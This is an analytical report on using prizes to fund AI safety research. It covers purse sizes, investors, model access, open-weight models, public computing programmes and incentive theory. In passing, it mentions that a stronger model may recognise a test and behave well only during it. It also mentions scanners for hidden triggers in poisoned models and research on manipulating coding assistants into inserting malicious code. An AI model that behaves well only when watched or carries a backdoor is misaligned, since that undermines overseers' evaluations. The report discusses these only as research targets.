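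With a purse of $20 million, the academics would enter if they had at least a 9% chance of winning, while the frontier researchers would need a 70% chance. A purse of this size mainly attracts people who have little income to lose and can get computing cheaply, whether or not they are excellent researchers. It also favours overconfident teams, which will enter when equally skilled but more realistic teams stay out. Teams that have almost finished the work also have an advantage, because they have little left to spend, but paying them would produce little work that wouldn't have happened anyway.

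A larger purse does not necessarily change who enters. With a purse of $112 million, academic teams would have a reason to keep entering until each had only a 1.6% chance of winning. By then, the frontier team's chance might be well below the 12.5% it needs. With $1 billion, academic teams would keep entering until their chance was 0.18%, and the frontier team would need 1.4%. In both cases, as long as more academic teams are waiting to enter, the frontier team will join only if it is nearly eight times as likely to win as the last academic team.

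In practice, capable academic teams and donated computing would eventually run out. The frontier team might also have an advantage of at least eight to one on some problems, especially those that require experience with the strongest models. A very large prize could then attract that team. But a funder that already knows which six researchers it wants can pay them the $14 million directly. Delaney recommends prizes only when the winner is hard to predict, and otherwise funding the obvious candidate in advance.

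### Investors who share the risk

These break-even prizes assume that researchers care only about the average outcome. With a $112 million prize, each member of the frontier team would receive $18.7 million if the team won, but would have a seven-in-eight chance of giving up $2 million in pay and getting nothing. Most people would want better terms than that, so the prize needed to persuade six people to resign could be well above $112 million.

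Investors could take over most of this risk by paying the researchers' salaries and the computing bill in return for most or all of the prize money. An investor can also back several teams. If eight equally good teams entered a contest that one of them was certain to win, an investor who backed all eight would spend $112 million and collect $112 million. Investors can therefore bring the required purse down towards the break-even figure, but no lower, because the work still costs the same.

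Investors also want a return. If they put up the $14 million at the start and expect 20% a year, they need to get back $20.2 million on average after two years, so the prize has to be about $161 million. Vague rules would raise the figure further, because they make it easier for the sponsor to refuse to pay. Investors can spread the risk that one team fails by backing others, but a sponsor's refusal would hurt all the teams at once.

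A funder can achieve some of the same effect with a grant. If it pays for the frontier team's $2 million of computing, the team's cost falls to $12 million and the required prize falls by $16 million, to $96 million. The funder's average cost is unchanged, since it would pay for the computing of all eight teams to get one winner. The researchers risk less of their own money, but the funder has to decide which teams deserve the computing.

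### Purses in the billions

Some supporters of pull funding argued in 2026 for prizes large enough to create an industry. With billions of dollars on offer, investors would start companies, hire managers and engineers, and decide which approaches to back, much as they do for commercial AI. Donors would only have to choose the goals and decide how much each was worth. This appeals to donors with plenty of money but few people who can judge proposals. Its main weakness is that companies that exist only to win a prize will do whatever the rules reward, so donors would have to get the rules right before anyone had tried them. The companies may also leave the field once they have won.

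A billion-dollar prize would be less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and no more than Meta reportedly offered a single researcher. It may therefore be large enough to compete for some frontier lab staff, but not for all of them at once.

Delaney considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment. Because he doubts that anyone can write the technical criteria, a diverse panel of safety researchers would have to agree, with high certainty, that the problem was solved. He does not think one big prize at the end is best, since progress will probably come in many smaller steps. The entry condition also counts against a single prize, because someone who contributes one important step would have to multiply the prize by the chance that the panel ever pays, the chance that it includes them, and their share.

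A reader of Delaney's essay proposed dividing the money up instead. Under this "rolling hindsight" prize, juries would reward whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years, starting in 2027. Ten successive juries would judge each year's work, the first one year later and the last ten years later, and each would award $10 million. That makes 100 awards and $1 billion in total. Payments would start in the second year, peak at $100 million in the eleventh and end in the twentieth. A contribution that looked impressive at first but turned out to be useless would win early awards but not later ones.

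This is a recognition prize that researchers would know about in advance. They would receive a total of $100 million for each year's work, spread over ten annual payments. If they discount future money by 10% a year, those payments are worth about $61 million at the end of the year in which they do the work. Someone who gives up $1 million for that year must therefore expect to win about 1.6% of the money the ten juries award for it, which is a lot for one person in a growing field. The juries might also reward people whose employers had already paid them well for the same work.

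### Paying later

Another 2026 argument for prizes is that donors can keep their money invested until someone wins. Many potential AI safety donors hold shares in AI companies, and if those investments grow quickly, Delaney thinks waiting could easily more than double the value of a donation. For example, a donor whose investments grow by 40% a year needs to set aside only $57 million today to pay a $112 million prize in two years. Delaney adds that advanced AI may by then be able to help judge the entries, which would save experts the time they now spend assessing grant applications.

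A reader of the same essay replied that entrants discount delayed money too. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year. The donor gains by waiting only if it expects a higher return than the entrants do.

Applying this to the frontier team removes the whole saving. If, for simplicity, the team's $14 million cost all falls at the start, that sum would have grown to $27.4 million after two years at 40% a year. The team therefore needs a prize of about $220 million instead of $112 million. To pay it, the donor must set aside $112 million today, the same amount as if nobody's investments were growing.

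How much donors save by paying later depends on who enters. People at frontier developers receive much of their pay in shares of AI companies, and they may expect returns as high as the donors do. If so, delaying payment would save the least on the people who are most expensive to attract. Academics with ordinary savings might accept a later payment more readily, unless they had to borrow to cover living expenses until then.

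A donor who promises a fixed sum and invests the money in AI companies could be unable to pay the full prize if their shares fall. Delaney recommends holding the prize money in a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy. Entrants might also want the money in safer investments, which would reduce the return that made paying later attractive.

### Medals and money

These calculations include only money, but the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939 suggest that inventors also wanted other things. The Society announced a year ahead which kinds of farm machinery it hoped to improve, and offered cash, medals or both for the best entries. Its engineers tested the machines, for instance by measuring how much force it took to pull each plough. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the Society gave 1,986 awards.

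*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses these records to compare the effects of medals and money. The cash prizes averaged only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. The Society's stewards reported in 1848 that implement makers all agreed that even a winning entry didn't cover their expenses and lost time.

Brunt and colleagues estimated how entries and patents in each type of machinery changed with the prizes on offer. They controlled for lasting differences between types, events that affected every type in a given year, and gradual trends.

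| Change in the prizes on offer | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | Less than 1% more |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 12–16% more |

A medal cost the Society little, although adding one is not equivalent to doubling the prize money. Entries rose by 23% when the Society offered twice as many cash prizes of the same average value, but fell slightly when it offered larger prizes without offering more of them. Inventors seem to have cared more about winning a prize than about its size.

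The gold medal results are less certain than the table suggests. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years covered, often together with cash. Once Brunt and colleagues took the cash into account, the effect of gold medals on entries over the full period was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect of silver medals, which were much more common, hardly changed.

Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect of medals or money on the number of patents over the whole century. They found effects only between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes between three groups of machinery on a fixed cycle. They consider the evidence from these years the most reliable, because the Society could not direct prizes towards fields that were already advancing quickly. They also looked at patents that inventors later paid £50 to renew, which were probably more valuable.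 An extra medal was associated with 18% more of these, although this estimate was sensitive to whether they included cash prizes.

Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors had moved from one type of machine to another to follow the prizes, and patents in the chosen fields also rose among inventors who never entered a competition. They could not rule out that some inventors held back a machine until its turn in the prize cycle, or took out a patent because they feared that rivals at the show would copy their machines.

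The medals were valuable because they helped inventors sell machines. A winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers, and a typical show had about 100,000 visitors. Most safety researchers have no product to sell, so the nearest equivalent for them may be a job offer, and frontier developers pay the most. A prestigious safety prize could therefore move talented outsiders into those companies, the opposite of what a sponsor of outside research wants.

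The Society also had to spend money to make its medals prestigious. Brunt and colleagues' figures imply that it paid less than £150 a year in cash prizes on average, in 1871 prices, whereas an 1878 estimate put the trials' cost at £2,000 a year. Farmers valued the medals because engineers had tested the machines. A sponsor who wants an AI safety medal to be valued as highly may have to spend far more on testing than on the award.

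### When teams spend more than the purse

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for suborbital spaceflight, and a team won it in 2004. Brunt and colleagues note that the 26 competing teams together spent more than $100 million. On average, each team spent almost $4 million. If all the teams had been equally likely to win, each team's expected winnings would have been about $385,000.

Teams that behaved like this must have expected benefits beyond the cash, such as publicity or a future business, or overestimated their chances of winning. If the other benefits of winning a safety prize were worth nine times the cash, a purse of $11.2 million would be enough for the frontier team that otherwise needs $112 million.

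Few safety problems are likely to have that kind of appeal. Space travel is exciting to watch and has paying customers, while most people would find it hard to follow a contest to detect deception in a language model. The Ansari prize is also famous partly because teams spent so much on it, so it is a poor guide to what an average prize would attract. Delaney suggests choosing interesting problems and getting well-known people to endorse the prize, since publicity can attract more effort than the money alone would justify. He also warns that public prizes don't suit sensitive subjects.

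A large prize does not guarantee good entries. In the discussion of Delaney's essay, one reader thought that the book review contests run by the blog Astral Codex Ten were very good at finding talented writers, while contests with much larger prizes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, for criticism and for new causes to support, produced weaker work. This is one person's opinion, and the contests were for essays, not years of research. The same reader still supported ambitious prizes, especially advance market commitments. Another reader pointed out that money can help a new prize become prestigious.

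The reader who compared the contests thought organisers should put more effort into finding potential entrants, giving them quick feedback and reducing what they have to give up. For a team with a one-in-eight chance of winning, every dollar saved on the cost of taking part lowers the required prize by eight dollars. If the contest took one month instead of two years, the six frontier researchers would give up a total of $500,000 in pay, which a $4 million prize would cover, excluding any computing costs. They would lose no salary on a puzzle they could attempt in their spare time. Small prizes can therefore attract frontier researchers to short, self-contained problems if their employers let them enter, but not to work that requires them to resign.

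## Can outside teams compete without the strongest models?

Academic teams cost less than frontier researchers, but they need a suitable model to study. Developers decide who may use their strongest models and for what, and more prize money does not change that. An outside team can use the access developers sell to everyone, ask for more access, or work on an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download.

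### Levels of model access

Researchers with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as covering the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Training data, source code and company records form a separate category, since a team could see a developer's records without seeing inside the model.

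| Access | What a team can do | A safety study that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Send inputs and read outputs | Measuring how often disguised requests get harmful instructions out of the model |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the team's own examples | Testing whether a little extra training removes the safeguards |
| Internal activations | Read the numbers inside the model as it works | Building a detector for answers that the model internally treats as false |
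| Full weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Scanning for hidden triggers, or disabling parts of the model to see which ones cause a behaviour |
| Unreleased models | Test a model before its launch, or a version without safeguards | Finding out whether it can carry out a cyberattack when it doesn't refuse |
| Training records | Examine the data, code and logs | Tracing a harmful behaviour to the examples that taught it |

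Developers have security reasons to limit outside access to their models. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), people who can see activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each parameter would change the output) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. The paper suggests letting researchers work through an interface on the developer's own servers or on the developer's premises. Either way, the model stays with the company, but the company has to provide staff and equipment, and it can see what the researchers are doing.

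In practice, outsiders mostly get the level of access in the top row of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside testers often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and that access to a model's internals, its training data or the company's own test results is very limited. Some systems are unavailable to outsiders. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026 as unreleased.

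*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or interprets their internals, because outsiders don't have enough information to rule out other explanations for what they find. It also argues that better reported performance alone doesn't justify choosing a closed model over an open-weight one. If that is right, many safety contests should use open-weight models even when a developer offers something stronger. However, the results may be less applicable to the systems that worry funders most.

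### How far open-weight models trail

How much outside teams lose by using open-weight models depends partly on how far those models trail the best closed ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, in the first months of 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2. The two scores' error ranges overlap.

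Estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show that the lag is longer for some abilities than for others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives another estimate for cybersecurity, which is lower than the six to ten months found in tests run between January and September 2025.

| Ability tested | Estimated lag | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | About 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
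| General | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | July 2026 | *Who Does Withholding Delay?* |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance, because that hides which capabilities open models trail in. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an example. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's pre-release tests of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risks, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. But on Epoch AI's general index, it scored about 9 points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released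 two days after gpt-oss-120b.

The result also depends on whether one compares the best models or typical ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on detecting cyberattacks. The best open-weight and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on all five measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median closed model beat the median open-weight model on four of the five, by up to 0.14. Contest teams can choose the best open-weight model for their task, so the comparison between the best models matters more to them.

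Open-weight models are already strong enough for outsiders to study serious dangers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An outside team could develop a contest entry on defences against such attacks without asking any developer's permission.

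Open-weight models also need safety research of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make people install a fix. A method for making open-weight models safer before release would therefore be valuable even if it didn't work on closed models.

### Do findings carry over to stronger models?

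Two models can have similar scores and still fail in different ways. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on cancer-treatment decisions. Four of the five open-weight models reached similar verdicts, which differed from those of a group of closed models that the paper describes as aggressive. This is only indirect evidence about safety, since cancer care differs greatly from deception or sabotage. Still, if a contest team tests its method on four open-weight models, the results may be closer to one independent test than four, and the models may not be the kind the sponsor cares about.

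A sponsor can usually learn more from a method's failure on a weak model than from its success. The trigger scanner described earlier worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. If it had failed on them, a sponsor would have had little reason to expect it to work on a much larger model. Its success doesn't show that it would, because a larger model might store what it has memorised differently, and its developer might have trained it in another way.

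How well a finding carries over to stronger models also depends on why the method works. A method for reading activations that relies on a basic feature of how language models process text has a good chance of working on a stronger model of the same design. Tests for deception are less likely to carry over, because a stronger model may recognize a test and behave well only during it. Teams studying a weaker model without that ability would not see the problem.

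Long projects add to the lag. If a team starts with an open-weight model that is four months behind the frontier and spends twelve months on its research, the model will be 16 months behind when the team finishes. The team can repeat its main experiments on a newer model, but this requires more computing time at the end of the project, when its budget may have run out.

### Public computing as funding in kind

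Downloading an open-weight model is free, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Several governments therefore give researchers computing time instead of money. The largest US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 research projects, according to the NSF. The agency is now making it permanent and has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, mainly to pay for coordination, a web portal and user support. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes the centre's duties.

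NAIRR has little computing power compared with the AI companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's systems had the computing power of about 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. About 87.5% of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. CSET counted about 3.3 million hours of computing time set aside for AI projects. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that researchers asked for nearly 100 million hours in the first year. The pilot gained new machines during that time, so the two figures don't give an exact success rate, but demand was clearly far above supply.

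Applicants to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, such as a university, a non-profit or a small company with a federal grant. US citizenship is generally not required. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes the process. A team sends a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers assess it, and a committee matches successful projects to machines. The decision takes up to three months, and the team must use its computing time within a year. A smaller start-up award takes two weeks to approve and lasts up to three months.

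Two of these conditions would affect a team in a prize contest. Results must be open, which could help rivals if the team publishes before the contest closes. Independent researchers also can't apply on their own, although one attraction of a prize is that anybody can enter.

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) is built around Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). First-time users can request up to 10,000 chip-hours, and small companies developing products up to 20,000. For larger projects, the *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million chip-hours in total, about a sixth of the machine's maximum yearly capacity. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and the organisers could use a lottery to choose among the strong ones.

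It is less clear how much of this time goes to safety research. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* gives an early list of focus areas that included AI safety by name. The 2025 list instead mentions interpretability, security and trust, in the same item as scientific discovery. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some clearly relevant projects, such as a service for studying the internal computations of large language models and research on manipulating coding assistants into inserting malicious code. But the NSF picked these as highlights, so they are weak evidence about the programme as a whole.

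The British call gave priority to fields such as fusion energy, materials science and medical research, and did not list AI safety. A safety team could still have applied under novel algorithms, but it would have had to present its work as a contribution to science. STFC (2024) lists the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), among the bodies with a share of the Isambard machines. The UK's Alignment Project also provides computing with some of its grants.

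AI developers contribute credits that pay for queries to their closed models. According to the NSF, OpenAI offered NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to Claude, but for work on climate change. Michael and Middelkoop's sample applications include one for $16,000 in OpenAI credits over a year, so $1 million would support about 60 projects of that size. Contest organisers can also pass credits on to competitors, as they did for the AI Cyber Challenge finalists.

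### What an allocation is worth

Each chip in Isambard-AI contains one H100, according to Isambard's documentation, so commercial H100 prices roughly indicate what time on it is worth. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price for time reserved in advance at $5.97 per chip-hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a market median of $3.39.

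| UK allocation | Chip-hours | Value at $3.39 an hour | Value at $5.97 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest award for first-time users | 10,000 | $33,900 | $59,700 |
| Smallest award in the open call | 50,000 | $169,500 | $298,500 |
| Largest award in the open call | 1.4 million | $4.7 million | $8.4 million |
| The whole open call | 8 million | $27.1 million | $47.8 million |

For comparison, AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes cash grants of up to £200,000 each, or $260,000 at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The smallest award in the open call was worth about as much as the largest of these grants, and the largest award was worth 18 to 32 times as much. Even so, at $5.97 an hour, the whole call was worth only about 18 hours of Anthropic's computing spending in the second quarter of 2026.

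A team can do a lot with the smallest award. One of Michael and Middelkoop's sample applications asks for 50,000 hours on one type of chip, plus time on another, for about 200 training runs. That would be enough for many studies of medium-sized models, but far too little to train a frontier model.

A chip-hour is usually worth less to a team than its market price, because the team can't spend it on anything else. The $260,000 grant could pay one academic on $150,000 a year for about 21 months. An Isambard award doesn't cover salaries, and a company also has to put in its own money. In the open call, computing could make up at most 70% of a small company's costs on an industrial research project. If the smallest award is valued at $5.97 per chip-hour, such a company would have to spend at least $128,000 itself.

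An award of GPU hours protects a team from price rises. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%. Such a rise means a cash grant buys 29% fewer hours, but doesn't change an award made in hours. Prices can also fall. A 2024 slide from ExCALIBUR, a British supercomputing programme, put an Amazon machine with eight H100s at about $100 an hour, or $12.50 per chip, more than twice the 2026 price.

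### Should a funder buy access before offering a prize?

Outside teams can't use public computing time to run a closed model, because the developer keeps the model's weights. API credits let them query the model, but only as ordinary customers can. A funder could therefore spend millions on computing without giving anyone a better view of how the strongest models work.

But donated computing makes a large difference to teams that can't finance themselves. The six academics in the earlier example needed $2 million of computing, or between 335,000 and 590,000 H100-hours at the prices above. The largest UK award would more than cover this. Donated computing more than halved the prize they needed and spared them from raising the $2 million before they started.

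Uncertain access raises the required prize in a similar way. Suppose a team has to do most of its work before it learns whether the developer will let it test its method on a closed model. If C is the team's cost, p its chance of winning with access and q its chance of getting access, the prize must be at least

C / (p × q).

The table applies this to the six academics, with p at one in eight.

| | Access guaranteed | One-in-four chance of access |
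|---|---|---|
| **Donated computing** | $14.4m | $57.6m |
| **Team buys computing** | $30.4m | $121.6m |

When access is uncertain, the sponsor has to pay four times as much for each success. If access is impossible, no prize is large enough. A sponsor who wants results on closed models should therefore agree with a developer, before announcing the prize, on which models the teams can use, what they can do with them and for how long. If no developer agrees, the money would do more good in a contest on open-weight models.

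If teams get access first, somebody has to choose who receives scarce computing time or a place on a developer's premises, a choice that prizes avoid. Funders can reduce this problem by giving many teams small allocations, as NAIRR's start-up awards do, and then giving more to those that pass an early test. They could also use a lottery like the UK's, which gives less conventional proposals a chance once they have met a minimum standard.

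If entrants only have to find questions that make a public model misbehave, a few thousand dollars of credits may be enough, and the sponsor can announce the prize straight away. If they have to train or alter an open-weight model, the sponsor needs to provide computing power first, at least to teams without a rich employer.

A sponsor could also include closed models without giving outsiders direct access to them. Teams would develop their methods on open-weight models, and in the final round the closed model's developer would run the best methods on its own system and report how well they worked. This would show whether the methods carry over, and the weights would never leave the company. The developer would have a conflict of interest in testing its own model, so the sponsor would need an independent evaluator to watch the tests or repeat them.

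## Do prizes favour incremental results that are easy to show?

A common objection to prizes is that teams work on whatever the judges can score, so they make small improvements to known methods and neglect work whose value is hard to demonstrate by the deadline. Economic theory partly supports this objection, but some contests have encouraged original work.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how to pay somebody who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

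Incentive pay makes people work harder and also changes what they work on. Suppose a safety team has built a tool for detecting deception in language models. The team can spend time raising the tool's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, or working out why the tool succeeds. The sponsor can see the score but can't measure understanding. With no reward for the score, the team spends 20 hours a week on each task because its members care about both. Suppose each increase in the reward then adds eight hours of benchmark work a week, four from working longer and four from time the team would have spent on understanding.

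Suppose also that the sponsor needs both kinds of work, because a detector that nobody understands may fail on the next model, and an explanation protects nobody without a working detector. A simple measure of value is then the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, which is zero if the team skips either task.

| Reward for the score | Hours on the benchmark | Hours on understanding | Total hours | Value to the sponsor |
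|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Level 1 | 28 | 16 | 44 | 448 |
| Level 2 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 432 |
| Level 3 | 44 | 8 | 52 | 352 |
| Level 4 | 52 | 4 | 56 | 208 |
| Level 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A small reward helps because the team works longer and still spends a good deal of time on understanding. At level 3, the sponsor gets less than with no reward. A sponsor who looked only at the benchmark might not notice, because the score probably keeps rising as the team spends more and more time on it.

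Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward. If α is the payment for each unit of measured work, then

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value to the sponsor of one more hour of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the team drops for each extra hour of measured work, which is half an hour in the example. The numerator is the value of an extra hour on the benchmark minus the value of the understanding it displaces. In the example, if an hour of understanding is worth more than twice as much as an hour on the benchmark, the sponsor should not reward the score at all. The denominator lowers the reward further if the score is noisy (σ²) and the team dislikes risk (r). C₁₁ and the other terms in C describe how the team's cost of working rises with its hours.

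In one version of the model, the team doesn't mind which task it works on, so even a small reward for the score draws all of its effort to the benchmark. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no performance bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since a hurried builder might sacrifice quality, which the owner can't easily measure.

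If work on each task instead helps with the other, C₁₂ is negative, and a reward for the score also increases the time spent on understanding. This may be true of some safety problems. Microsoft's trigger scanner, for example, depends on an insight into how poisoned models behave. A prize for a score therefore discourages deeper work mainly when teams can raise the score without doing that work.

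The model describes a worker who receives a fixed wage and may also receive a bonus. Salaried academics are closer to this position than a prize team with no other income, which is more exposed to the problem because nobody pays for the hours it spends on understanding. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to somebody else. A sponsor could likewise offer a prize for the best detector and give a different team a grant to study why the leading detectors work.

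### The Netflix Prize

In 2006, the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani report in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011) that 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries. After almost three years, three teams working together met the target and won the money.

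Netflix adopted two prediction methods from an early stage of the contest but never used the complete winning system, which combined the predictions of a very large number of models. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of building the system into the live service. The company was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming films, and could now learn from what people watched as well as from how they rated it.

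The rules rewarded accuracy but not simplicity or ease of use, so teams had reason to add another model for a tiny gain. Netflix still benefited, since the two early methods were real improvements. But most of the value came well before anyone reached 10%, while the grand prize rewarded the last few steps. A safety sponsor could easily make the same mistake by setting a demanding target for detecting deception without limiting how much computing power the detector uses. The winning entry might then be too slow for any developer to run on every conversation.

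### Tolerating early failure

Even a perfect measure can discourage original work if the sponsor applies it too early. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a researcher who can repeat a known method (exploitation) or try a new one (exploration) over two periods. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but an early success would show that it is better than the known one.

Suppose a safety team's usual method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of being good, meaning it succeeds 90% of the time, and a 60% chance of being poor, meaning it succeeds 10% of the time. The chance of success on the first try is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. If the first try succeeds, the new method is probably good, and the chance of success on the next try rises to about 79%. If the first try fails, the team goes back to its usual method.

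Exploring averages 1.04 successes over the two periods and the usual method averages 1.00, so the sponsor should prefer exploring. But the team's choice depends on which successes the sponsor pays for.

| The sponsor pays for | Chance of payment with the usual method | Chance of payment if the team tries the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first period | 50% | 42% |
| Success in the second period | 50% | 62% |
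| Success in both periods | 25% | 33% |

A team that works over two periods will tend to repeat what it knows if the prize is for the first period's result, and to explore if the prize is for the second's, provided that exploring costs no more. In Manso's model, the contract that best encourages exploration pays for two successes in a row or for a success after a failure, but not for an early success alone. For very risky ideas, it can even pay for failure in the first period, because an early failure may be better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried something new.

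The sponsor also has to commit to the later payment in advance. Manso finds that encouraging exploration costs more with a series of short contracts than with one long contract, and that in some cases short contracts can't encourage it at all. A prize that the sponsor might not renew each year would have the same weakness.

A single prize with a distant deadline fits this advice quite well, since early failures don't count against a team. However, a team with little money may have to stop after an early failure. Milestone payments would help, but they usually reward early success, which favours familiar methods. A funder could avoid this by paying teams at the halfway stage for running a careful experiment and reporting it honestly, whatever the result.

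*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory. People ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, recipe and colour. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school district and change almost everything else. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half of the profits from only the last ten. Each group had about 50 people.

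By the end, 80% of the people paid only for the later rounds had found the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid a share of all profits. People paid a share of all profits tended to fine-tune the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored a lot but less systematically, and only 55% kept careful notes, compared with 82% of those paid for the later rounds.

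Ederer and Manso also told some people who were paid only for the later rounds that the experiment would end early if their profits in the first ten rounds were too low. Only 45% of them found the best location. When Ederer and Manso promised compensation to anyone whose experiment ended early, the share rose to 65%. Contest organisers who eliminate the lowest-scoring teams halfway through may discourage exploration in the same way, and paying eliminated teams could undo some of the damage. The experiment used an artificial task, and a session lasted about an hour, so the percentages are a poor guide to how large these effects would be in research that takes years.

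### When contests encourage original work

A prize can also push people towards original work, because someone who needs to come first gains little from a safe entry that is likely to finish fifth. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this in a software contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a life sciences company. The 184 people who signed up included university students and employees of technology companies; 91 people formed 39 teams and 93 entered alone. They had 54 hours to design software to help small clinics and laboratories access good medical equipment.

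After entries closed, the organisers randomly split the teams and individuals into two groups that competed separately. In one group, the best entry won $15,000. In the other, ten entries shared the same sum, with $6,000 for the first and $600 for each of the last six. Judges from industry and universities didn't know which group an entry came from. They scored each entry's novelty compared with existing products, along with four other qualities such as how well it worked.

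| Result | Ten prizes | One prize | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that submitted a project | 30.3% | 33.3% | 0.711 |
| Average overall rank (higher is better) | 2.43 | 2.74 | 0.227 |
| Average novelty rank (higher is better) | 2.61 | 3.21 | 0.042 |

Entries competing for a single prize ranked almost a quarter higher on novelty than those competing for several prizes, and people were about as likely to enter under either structure. Most participants, including the winner of the $15,000 prize, still said afterwards that they preferred several prizes.

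The evidence is thin, because only 42 entries reached the judges. In a 2020 working paper of the same title, Graff Zivin and Lyons say they had planned for a sample about twice as large. Entries in the single-prize group were not clearly better on any of the other four qualities. However, Graff Zivin and Lyons had predicted an effect only on novelty, which makes it less likely that they picked out a lucky result.

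The effect on novelty was larger in teams. Teams competing for one prize ranked 24% higher on novelty than those competing for ten, and 70% of them submitted a project, compared with 47%. People working alone showed a smaller difference in novelty that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the effects on teams and individuals could also be due to chance (p = 0.619), so the published figures don't firmly support Challenge Works' conclusion that teams accounted for almost all of the increase. The working paper reported that people who were more willing to take risks gained more from the single prize, but the published version found no evidence of this.

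The strength of the competition also affects how original entries are. Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied commercial logo design contests and measured originality from the content of the designs. When competition became more intense, designers were more likely to try original ideas than to adjust their earlier entries. When it became very heavy, they stopped putting effort into the contest. An organiser who wants original work therefore needs enough good competitors to make a safe entry unattractive, but not so many that people give up.

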